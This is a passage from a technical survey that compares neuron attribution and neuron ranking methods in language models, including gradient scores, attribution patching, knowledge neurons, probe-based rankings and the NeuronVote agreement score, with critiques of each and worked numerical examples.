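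The assumption fails when the model is confident. Suppose the probability of an answer is $1/(1+e^{-s})$ and one neuron supplies all of $s = 6$. The probability is 0.998 and would fall to 0.5 without the neuron, a drop of 0.498. But the curve is nearly flat at $s = 6$, so the score is only 0.015, less than a thirtieth of the actual drop. Yamamoto and colleagues give more weight to questions the model answers confidently because they expect these to be more reliable, but the score is also most likely to underestimate a neuron's effect on those questions.

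Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, averaged this score over training examples from seven tasks, including law, medicine and mathematics. They then set the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons to zero and tested the models on new examples. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy on medical questions fell from 79.4% to 0.5%. When they zeroed the same number of random neurons instead, accuracy was 76.9%.

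These drops are too large to be a loss of medical or legal knowledge alone. Qwen3-14B scored 0.8% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, where guessing would give 50%. The model had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. In both Qwen models, switching off one task's neurons also brought scores on nearly all the other tasks close to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 2,055 of the 5,570 neurons in each task's top 0.5% were shared by all seven tasks. Onami and colleagues report that once they excluded the shared neurons, the rest were specific to their task.

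Before choosing neurons for cultural knowledge, Yamamoto and colleagues removed the credit a neuron gets for merely helping the model choose an option. They scored each neuron again on prompts that had the answer choices and instructions but no question, and subtracted this score from the first. They then dropped neurons that scored highly on simple reading questions whose answer was a country named in the passage, since those neurons might only track country names.

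### Comparing two inputs

The activation-times-gradient method compares a neuron's actual value with zero, while attribution patching compares it with the neuron's value on a contrasting input. Attribution patching uses the formula $\Delta v \cdot \partial m/\partial v$ from the start of this report, where $\Delta v$ is the difference in activation and $m$ summarises the output.

The choice between activation times gradient and attribution patching matters for neurons that are always on. If the neuron with an activation of 5 on singular nouns and 7 on plural ones has a gradient of 0.1, activation times gradient gives it a score of 0.7 on a plural noun. Attribution patching gives it 0.2, because only the difference of 2 depends on whether the noun is singular or plural. A neuron with an activation of 100 on every input could get a huge score from activation times gradient but would get zero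 from attribution patching. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B raise the same problem.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching on 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. One pair of inputs was "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They defined $m$ as the difference between the raw scores of the two answers, which avoids the flat part of the probability curve. In the example above, $m$ would be $s$, and the estimate would be exact.

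They describe attribution patching as an approximation of a neuron's causal role rather than a direct test, so they followed it with interventions. For each task, they set the top 0.1% of neurons to their values on the contrasting input and measured accuracy on the 45 other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks from the same domain, such as formal or social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. This is better evidence than a drop on the same prompts, because they chose the neurons on one task and tested them on another. But the drop within a domain ranged from 7.9% for social reasoning to 32.0% for formal reasoning.

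Arora and colleagues used another variant, relevance patching, on Llama 3.1 8B. It keeps the difference in activations but replaces the ordinary gradient with one from a linearised copy of the network. One way to linearise a function is to treat its output as a fixed multiple of its input. In the redundant pair, the function $\min(1, x)$ receives $x = 2$ and returns 1, so the multiple is 0.5. With a baseline of zero, each neuron scores 0.5, the same as with joint integrated gradients, but the method needs only one backward pass. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found sets of neurons about as small and as faithful to the model's behaviour as sets of sparse-autoencoder features. The scores are still estimates, as the failed steering of the "state" neurons showed.

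### Scores without gradients

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid backward passes altogether. A neuron adds a vector to the stream of information that passes from layer to layer. The model's final weights can turn any vector in that stream into a probability for each word, so the researchers compare the probability of the correct word $w$ with and without the neuron's contribution:

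$$\mathrm{Imp} = \log p(w \mid x + v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's output vector times its activation, and $x$ is the stream just before the feed-forward part adds its output. $v$ alone doesn't determine how much the neuron changes a word's probability. Suppose $x$ gives four possible words scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these scores raises the probability of the first word from 0.03 to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect, because raising every score by 3 changes no probabilities.

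To compare this score with seven others, the researchers chose ten feed-forward neurons per sentence, set them to zero, and measured the probability of the correct answer. These are the averages for 3,141 sentences in Llama-7B, an early Meta model:

| Neurons chosen by | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|
| None switched off | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 9.2% |
| Increase in probability | 10.0% |
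| Log probability from the neuron's vector alone | 10.8% |
| Activation size divided by the word's rank | 13.0% |
| The word's rank in the neuron's output | 18.1% |
| Length of the output vector | 21.3% |
| Activation size times length | 22.6% |
| Activation size | 22.9% |

Switching off the ten most active neurons slightly raised the probability. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that some highly active neurons promote competing words. They acknowledge that they did not compare their score with gradients or causal interventions, so the table shows only that their score is the best of eight scores that take little compute.

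The score also counts only a neuron's direct effect on the final word, which is partly why the neurons it identifies are all in deep layers. A neuron in an early layer may matter because it activates a later one, even if its own vector has nothing to do with "Dublin". Yu and Ananiadou look for these neurons separately, by checking how well a neuron's output matches the input weights of the important later neurons. Setting 1,000 neurons found this way in the shallower layers to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 95% in Llama-7B, although few had outputs that a person could interpret.

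*NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) extended this approach from single sentences to concepts. They ran 2,000 hateful sentences through GPT-2 large and averaged the final-layer vectors into one "concept vector". They fed this vector back into the model as if it were a word, removed each neuron in turn, and added up the absolute changes in log probability for a list of hate-related words. Like Yu and Ananiadou, they converted the result of each removal into word probabilities without running the later layers.

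With $n$ neurons and $m$ examples, this takes about $n$ evaluations, while removing every neuron on every example takes $n \times m$. But GPT-2 large has 184,320 feed-forward neurons, so this method would still need about that many evaluations. Activation times gradient would need only 2,000 forward and backward passes for the same examples. The final-layer average is also an unnatural input, since the model was trained to receive word embeddings at that point.

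Zeroing the ten highest-scoring neurons lowered the average probability of the last word in ten hateful sentences to about 0.000005. The correct word ranked about 15,000th on average, and similarly low in all ten sentences. The model seems more likely to have lost its ability to predict text than to have lost a concept, and Kavuri and colleagues report no test of these neurons on harmless sentences. Their results for gender are more specific. Turning off one "female" neuron reduced the share of women's biographies for which the model favoured feminine words from 95.1% to 13.9%, but hardly changed its accuracy for men's biographies.

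### Eight scores compared

Shilov and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of gradient and activation scores, in Llama-3.1-8B. They used each score to pick the top five neurons per layer on a million prompts, then grouped these neurons into communities as before. They measured the share of 852,263 prompts on which at least one community passed their tests of necessity and sufficiency. The table gives this share for the first 10,000 communities. Unless otherwise noted, the gradient is of the log probability of the model's top prediction.

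| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the actual next word | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the gap between the top two words | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

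All five scores that use a gradient did at least twice as well as those that don't. The activation-only scores did no better than shuffled communities. Multiplying a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector ranks the neurons in a layer exactly as the "causal efficacy" measure behind H-neurons does for a single word, which is another reason to doubt that the measure deserves its name.

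The comparison tests how well a score supports this particular way of grouping neurons, but a score might find important neurons that don't form stable groups. It also leaves out integrated gradients, attribution patching and relevance patching, so it can't show whether the gradient score that takes the least compute is as good as these more careful methods.

Shilov and colleagues also checked their score against neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found in layer 18 by another method. For addition, the 40 neurons with the highest average scores included 17 of the 28 known ones. For questions about weekdays, they included 14 of 15. Forty neurons picked at random from the layer's 14,336 would usually include none of the known ones. The score therefore produces a good shortlist, but it can omit a substantial part of a known mechanism.

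### Do the neurons store knowledge?

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) object to the idea that these neurons store facts. They ran Dai and colleagues' search on BERT with grammar instead of facts, using sentence pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses".

The search worked as well for grammar as for facts. It found one neuron in layer 9 for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and another in layer 10 for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". The grammatical neurons were in the same upper layers as the factual ones, and the search needed similar cut-offs to find them. Setting the layer 9 neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words that the search had never used, such as "both" and "several". It also lowered the probability of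 "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron partly tracks which words tend to occur together.

Suppressing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice, and accuracy on the four sets of sentences fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. For facts, Yao and colleagues found that editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

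Niu and colleagues also argue that an edit to a model's knowledge should apply consistently to reversed statements and synonyms. A model edited to say that the capital of Canada is Rome should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", and one edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache should also recommend one for "tooth pain". They tested this with ROME, a 2022 method by Meng and colleagues that changes a feed-forward weight matrix. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, ROME produced the requested answer in at least 96% of cases, but it succeeded much less often on reversed statements and synonyms. After the toothache edit, for example, the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

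The consistency tests are a strong objection to calling the result of an edit "knowledge". They are less direct evidence against the gradient scores, because ROME doesn't use those scores to choose neurons. A model might also store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately. Changing only one would then be an incomplete edit, even if both were stored in feed-forward weights.

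The effects may also be small because the search keeps too few neurons. Dai and colleagues had already suggested that changing more neurons would make edits more successful, and Yu and Ananiadou's results support this. Zeroing 100 feed-forward and 200 attention neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by over 99%, compared with well under 1% for random neurons. But Yu and Ananiadou chose the neurons separately for each sentence and don't report how zeroing them affected unrelated facts, so their results don't show that these neurons store the answer.

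The grammar result shows that the search finds neurons that raise the probability of whatever word a researcher asks about. A model could still have neurons for facts as well, but "neurons that promote this answer" is a safer description of what the search finds than "knowledge neurons". Researchers still use the method to find candidates. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), for example, adopted a later version of integrated gradients after comparing how precisely published methods locate knowledge neurons.

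### The survey's ratings

The survey rates knowledge attribution as local, which is right for a single score. But Dai and colleagues' filter combines several paraphrases of a fact, and Onami and colleagues average over whole datasets, so "both" local and global would be more accurate, as for ablation. The averages can hide large differences between prompts. In Llama-7B, only 13 neurons were among the 300 most important for more than half of Yu and Ananiadou's questions about languages, compared with 95 for questions about months.

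Strictly, the input to knowledge attribution is a prompt and a word to predict. The survey lists the input as a concept or class and the output as neurons, but the concept comes from the researcher's choice of prompts, so the same search can return neurons for capitals or for plurals.

Gradient attribution deserves its high rating for scalability because activation times gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass per prompt, whatever the number of neurons. Integrated gradients with 20 steps in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers would need 640 passes, about 700 times fewer than zeroing each of the model's 458,752 neurons separately.

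The "no" ratings for human involvement and supervision are less accurate. Dai and colleagues needed the correct answer to every prompt and used paraphrase templates written by experts. Attribution patching needs carefully matched pairs of inputs. Shilov and colleagues avoided labels by scoring the model's top prediction, but such a score can't show which neurons help the model get a fact right.

The "yes" for causation overstates the evidence. A gradient is a property of the model's own computation, so these scores are closer to a causal effect than a probe's weights are, but they remain estimates until an intervention confirms them. Most studies intervene only on the top-scoring neurons, which can reveal false positives but misses important neurons with low scores. In a model as small as BERT-base, researchers could test every neuron. At the estimated 160 or so passes per second given above,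 zeroing each of its 36,864 neurons in turn on one prompt would take about four minutes.

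## Neuron rankings compared on the same model

Most of the studies so far used different models, texts and concepts, so their results don't show which method picks the best neurons. A fair comparison has to run several methods on the same model and data, and it needs a way to judge the rankings they produce. Judging the rankings is harder, because nobody has a list of the neurons a model uses for, say, grammatical number.

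Researchers usually judge a ranking by training a probe on only its top neurons and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that a good probe can make up for badly chosen neurons, so its accuracy is weak evidence of the ranking's quality. They also object that an accurate probe shows only that the neurons encode some information, not that the model uses it. They ran one experiment for each objection.

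### Separating the ranking from the probe

Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT (M-BERT) in three ways: by the weights of a linear probe, by the greedy search with a Gaussian probe, and by Probeless, which uses the difference between average activations.

The data covered nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish, Hindi and Turkish, and 13 grammatical attributes, such as number, gender, tense and part of speech. Not every language marks every attribute, so there were 52 pairs of language and attribute. The researchers tested each pair in layers 2, 7 and 12, for a total of 156 configurations.

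Earlier studies had tested each ranking with the probe that produced it, so high accuracy could come from either the ranking or the probe. Antverg and Belinkov therefore trained both kinds of probe on neurons from every ranking. They also reversed each ranking and added a random one, for a total of seven rankings and 14 combinations of ranking and probe. This let them compare probes on the same neurons and compare rankings using the same probe.

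In almost half of the configurations, the top neurons from any ranking gave higher accuracy than random neurons, which in turn did better than the bottom neurons from any ranking. In the other configurations, a random ranking could beat a supposedly optimal one.

Sometimes the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random neurons, or even with those from the bottom of a ranking, than the linear probe was with its own top neurons. By the usual standard of probe accuracy, a random ranking would then be better than the linear one. This happened in most part-of-speech configurations, probably because the Gaussian probe was memorising words. Many parts of speech, such as pronouns and determiners, contain only a few words, so a probe can label them just by recognising each word. Measured against control tasks with random labels, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian probe in every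 configuration once it used enough neurons.

In other configurations, the linear probe did better with random neurons than the Gaussian probe did with its own top-ranked neurons. In those configurations, few of the informative neurons had Gaussian-distributed activations. The Gaussian probe's accuracy fell as it received more neurons, sometimes below the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

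The comparison is more informative when the probe stays the same. Each probe did significantly better with top neurons than with random ones, so all three rankings contain real information. For small sets of neurons, even the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. For larger sets, it was more accurate with its own. This makes sense because the greedy Gaussian search tries every neuron as its first pick but checks a smaller share of the possible groups as the set grows. It also tends to skip informative neurons whose activations aren't Gaussian. The Probeless ranking usually came third.

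Fan and colleagues found a similar problem with probe accuracy in the original, English BERT. They trained a linear probe to tell words with a given part of speech from an equal number of other words, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The Lasso and Ridge rankings come from linear probes with an L1 and an L2 penalty, respectively, and IoU is the overlap score.

| Neurons chosen by | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 100 neurons |
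|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge (L2) | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Lasso (L1) | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Probeless | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| IoU | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Random | 81% | 86% | 92% |

With 100 neurons, a random selection scores only four points below the selections made by Lasso and Probeless. Information about parts of speech is evidently so widespread in BERT that this test can hardly distinguish a good ranking from a mediocre one.

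### Testing whether the model uses the neurons

For the second experiment, Antverg and Belinkov split the model at the layer under study. The lower part turns a word $w$ into a vector $h = E(w)$, and the upper part turns $h$ into an output word $D(h)$. Information is encoded if a probe can read it from $h$, and used if changing it in $h$ changes $D(h)$.

The researchers wanted to change one attribute of a word, such as its tense, and leave the rest alone. They counted outputs with the same lemma (dictionary form) but a different value of the attribute. When they changed the tense of "makes", the output "made" counted as a success, but "make" and "prepared" did not. They didn't count every change in the output, because damaging the vector would also change it.

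To change the attribute from value $z$ to value $z'$, they shifted each selected neuron $n$ along the line between its two averages:

$$h_n' = h_n + \alpha_n\,\big(q_n(z') - q_n(z)\big)$$

Here $q_n(z)$ is the neuron's average activation on words with value $z$. The factor $\alpha_n$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the bottom-ranked one. If the top neuron averages 5 on singular nouns and 7 on plural ones, a shift towards the plural raises its activation from 5 to 21.

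They also tried setting the same neurons to zero. These are the results for gender in Spanish, with the top 50 Probeless neurons in layer 2:

| Intervention | Output changed to a wrong word | Same lemma, different gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Shifted towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

About three quarters of the errors after shifting were of the intended kind. Zeroing the neurons did almost nothing. In most configurations, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, had no effect on the output. When errors appeared, the new words were mostly common ones such as "and", and after 600 to 700 neurons had been zeroed, the model mostly produced punctuation.

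The null result came from the choice of intervention, so someone who had tried only zeroing would have wrongly concluded that none of the rankings finds neurons that matter for gender. To see how this can happen, suppose ten neurons each have a value of 1 on feminine words and −1 on masculine words, and the model chooses the gender by the sign of their sum. On a feminine word, the sum is 10.

| Change to three of the ten neurons | New value of each | Sum | Output |
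|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | feminine |
| Set to zero | 0 | 7 | feminine |
| Set to the masculine average | −1 | 4 | feminine |
| Shifted by eight times the difference | −15 | −38 | masculine |

Zeroing three neurons removes their contribution, but the other seven still mark the word as feminine. A large enough shift in the three outweighs them. This shows that the three neurons can change the output, but the model may not depend on them at their normal values. The same doubt applies to the translation neuron that Bau and colleagues set to −20. Antverg and Belinkov tried maximum factors from 1 to 12 and chose 8, because smaller ones changed the attribute less often and larger ones caused more unrelated errors.

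Another limitation is that M-BERT could see every word in the sentence, so it only had to reproduce the word at each position. The neurons might only help the model copy a word's gender. Hiding the word would test whether they also help it choose the right gender from context, for example when an adjective has to agree with a noun.

### Which ranking finds neurons that the model uses?

Antverg and Belinkov shifted more and more neurons until the share of successful changes no longer clearly rose. They did this in three layers for eight pairs of language and attribute, covering English, Spanish and French. The table shows how often each ranking had the highest share of successes at that point, based on their published figures. They also tested another multilingual model (XLM-R) and three monolingual models.

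| Model | Probeless | Linear | Gaussian | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-BERT | 19 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| XLM-R | 11 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Single-language models | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Probeless came third in the probing experiment but is clearly first here for M-BERT. The Gaussian ranking, which picked the best small sets for probing, is last. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same. They could also zero many neurons without any effect, which fits this conclusion, although redundancy could explain it too.

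However, the comparison probably favours Probeless. Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between their averages, and the intervention shifts neurons by a multiple of the same difference. For an attribute with two values, no other 50 neurons would move the vector as far in total. If one neuron's averages differ by 0.52 and another's by 0.10, a factor of 8 moves them by 4.16 and 0.80. The Probeless neurons also caused more unrelated errors than the others, as expected from a larger shift. The linear ranking usually shares more neurons with Probeless than the Gaussian one does, so it may benefit too.

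This can't explain everything, because Probeless has the same advantage in XLM-R, where the linear ranking did nearly as well. For English tense, the linear ranking had the most successes in all nine comparisons. A fairer test would give each ranking the same total shift, or move neurons only as far as their usual values for the other attribute. Until then, the evidence that Probeless finds more of the neurons the model uses is suggestive but not strong.

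### Scoring rankings by agreement

Fan and colleagues compared more methods but didn't intervene on the model. They assumed that neurons selected by several methods are more informative than neurons selected by only one, and scored each method by its agreement with the others. They tested six methods (Probeless, IoU, the Gaussian ranking, Lasso, Ridge and the elastic net) on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

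Their main score, NeuronVote, is similar to a Borda count, an election in which voters rank the candidates. Each method $m$ has a list $S_m$ of its top $s$ neurons. To score one method, the software adds up the points each neuron $n$ receives from the other methods' lists:

$$\mathrm{points}(n) = \sum_{m' \neq m} \big(s - \mathrm{position\ of\ } n \mathrm{\ in\ } S_{m'}\big)$$

If positions start at zero and $s$ is 10, a neuron that is first on one list and third on another gets 10 + 8 = 18 points. The neurons with the most points form a consensus list, $S_{\mathrm{best}}$. NeuronVote is the overlap between this list and the method's own:

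$$\mathrm{NeuronVote}_m = \frac{|S_m \cap S_{\mathrm{best}}|}{|S_m \cup S_{\mathrm{best}}|}$$

A simpler score, AvgOverlap, ignores the order of the neurons and averages a method's overlap with each of the other methods. The table shows both scores for BERT, averaged over parts of speech, over layers 1, 6 and 12, and over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

| Method | NeuronVote | AvgOverlap |
|---|---|---|
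| Probeless | 0.532 | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | 0.514 | 0.258 |
| Lasso | 0.473 | 0.240 |
| IoU | 0.365 | 0.156 |
| Ridge | 0.362 | 0.177 |
| Gaussian | 0.169 | 0.086 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

For lists of 50 neurons, a score of 0.532 would mean that about 35 are also on the consensus list, and a score of 0.169 would mean that about 14 are. The Gaussian ranking therefore overlaps unusually little with the consensus, but far more than a random ranking would.

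Small differences in the table aren't reliable. Fan and colleagues also publish NeuronVote scores for each layer, and these average 0.479 for both elastic net and Lasso. They say Probeless scored highest in all layers and models. For parts of speech, this is true in eight of nine cases, with elastic net slightly ahead in BERT's first layer (0.501 against 0.497). For three semantic tags, such as present tense, Probeless led in six of nine cases. It is still the most consistent of the six methods.

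Only the closest pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, though Fan and colleagues write in their summary that the methods in general do. Probeless and elastic net shared 66% in one comparison, and elastic net and Lasso shared up to 64%. Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. Probeless and IoU shared at most 30%, although both work directly with activations.

Neurons were hardest to rank in the last layer. From layer 6 to layer 12, Lasso's score fell from 0.545 to 0.395 in BERT and from 0.471 to 0.267 in XLM-R. Fan and colleagues attribute this to strong correlations between neurons in the last layer. Lasso's L1 penalty picks almost arbitrarily among neurons that are nearly identical, so two methods can select different neurons that carry the same information. Ridge spreads weight across such neurons, and its score did not drop in the last layer of RoBERTa or XLM-R.

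### Does agreement show that a ranking is correct?

Agreement among these six methods is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be. Three of them are the same classifier with different penalties, and one of those three, elastic net, combines the penalties of the other two. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that methods with nearly identical rankings could form a "lobby" and outvote a better method, but they consider the most extreme case, in which a method finds entirely different neurons, "more theoretical than practical".

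Their own case study suggests that a lobby, in which similar methods raise each other's scores, is a practical concern. They introduced MeanSelect, which divides the Probeless score by the neuron's range of activation, to show how researchers could evaluate a new method. Its NeuronVote scores in BERT were 0.464, 0.476 and 0.402 for the three layers, well above those of Ridge and IoU. But its rankings agreed most with those of Probeless, the top-scoring method, and we would expect a slightly modified copy of that method to score well. Adding MeanSelect to the voters would also raise the score of Probeless.

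Probeless and the linear probes are also more alike than they seem. Fan and colleagues trained each probe on equal numbers of words with and without the concept. Suppose all the weights start at zero. The first training step then changes the weight $\theta_n$ of neuron $n$ in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_n}\bigg|_{\theta = 0} = \frac{1}{4}\big(\mu_n(C) - \mu_n(\hat{C})\big)$$

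where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss, without the penalty, and the bracket is the Probeless score. So the probe starts out by ranking neurons exactly as the size of the Probeless score does. Further training then takes into account how the neurons vary together, and a strong L1 penalty keeps the weights of neurons with small differences at zero. Some of the agreement between Probeless, Lasso and elastic net is therefore built into the mathematics. It isn't automatic, though, because the same is true of Ridge, which agrees with them much less.

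A method can also disagree with the others and still do well at what it was designed for. Ridge neurons gave the highest probe accuracy in BERT, and the Gaussian ranking gave the best small sets in M-BERT, but both have low agreement scores. The Gaussian ranking's low score matches its poor results when Antverg and Belinkov shifted neurons, which is some evidence in favour of voting. However, the two results may match because voting favours neurons with large differences between averages, and the intervention moved those neurons furthest.

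None of the six methods involves changing the model or examining its output, so even perfect agreement would show only that the neurons encode the concept, not that the model uses them. NeuronVote is still useful for seeing how a new method relates to older ones, and a score near 0.02 would be a sign that something has gone wrong.

### How Probeless can succeed while its formula fails

Probeless did well in both comparisons, yet the mean activation difference, which is the same formula, failed the missing-labels test of Oikarinen and colleagues.

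The two results are compatible because the test changes the labels for one neuron, while Probeless compares neurons on the same labels. Suppose someone deletes labels at random, and a share $r$ of the words now labelled as "not in the concept" do in fact belong to it. On average, the score becomes

$$\mu(C) - \big[(1-r)\,\mu(\hat{C}) + r\,\mu(C)\big] = (1-r)\,\big[\mu(C) - \mu(\hat{C})\big]$$

Every neuron's score shrinks by the same factor, so their order stays the same, apart from random noise. In the earlier example, with 5 of 10 labels missing among 10,000 texts, $r$ is only 0.0005, so the formula fails the test. Its insensitivity to missing labels also makes the ranking robust when they are missing at random.

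The failure also depends on how rare the concept is. Antverg and Belinkov compared plural words only with singular ones, so both groups were fairly large. If half of all words are plural and half of the plural labels are missing, $r$ is one third and the score falls by a third. The formula would then easily pass the check.

Missing labels can still distort the ranking if they aren't missing at random. If the only words labelled as plural are the names of animals, Probeless may pick neurons that respond to animals rather than to plurals.

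Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish explanations of what activates a neuron from explanations of how the neuron changes the output, and their checks cover only the first kind. The checks therefore can't show whether Probeless, which failed them, finds neurons the model uses.

### Comparisons in larger models

Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores in Llama-3.1-8B and judged each by the same interventions, which avoids the weakness of voting. In a vote, any agreement between the three activation-only scores might have counted in their favor, although none of them did better than shuffled groups. The comparison didn't include a probe or a difference of averages for a chosen concept, so it doesn't show how Probeless or a linear probe would do in Llama.

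Shilov and colleagues could also check their gradient score against the arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found by learning which parts of a layer's output control the answer. Such reference lists for grammatical concepts would be more useful than another vote between rankings.

Other recent comparisons suggest that no method is best for every task and model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scored several gradient methods by how well the components they select preserve a model's performance, where higher is better. For one type of subject–verb agreement, activation times gradient did nearly as well as integrated gradients (1.21 against 1.25), but for addition it did far worse (0.14 against 1.20). These components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the figures may differ for single neurons. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that its own score, which needs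 only forward passes, picked more effective neurons than gradients did in Qwen models but less effective ones in Llama models.

Yamamoto and colleagues' experiments on Gemma show that the distinction between encoded and used information also holds in models larger than BERT, but the order of the methods may change. Fan and colleagues and Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 outputs of a layer, whereas a layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, many of them close to zero on most tokens. Fifty neurons are 6.5% of a BERT layer but only 0.35% of the hidden units in a Llama layer. For units that are rarely active, the Gaussian assumption fits poorly and differences between averages may be tiny.

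The shifting test would also need a different design for Llama. M-BERT reproduces the word at each position, so a successful shift turns "sleeps" into "slept", but Llama predicts the next word. To test number neurons in Llama, a researcher could shift them at "parents" and check whether the predicted verb changes from "are" to "is". The researcher would use the same total shift for every ranking and shift random neurons as a control.
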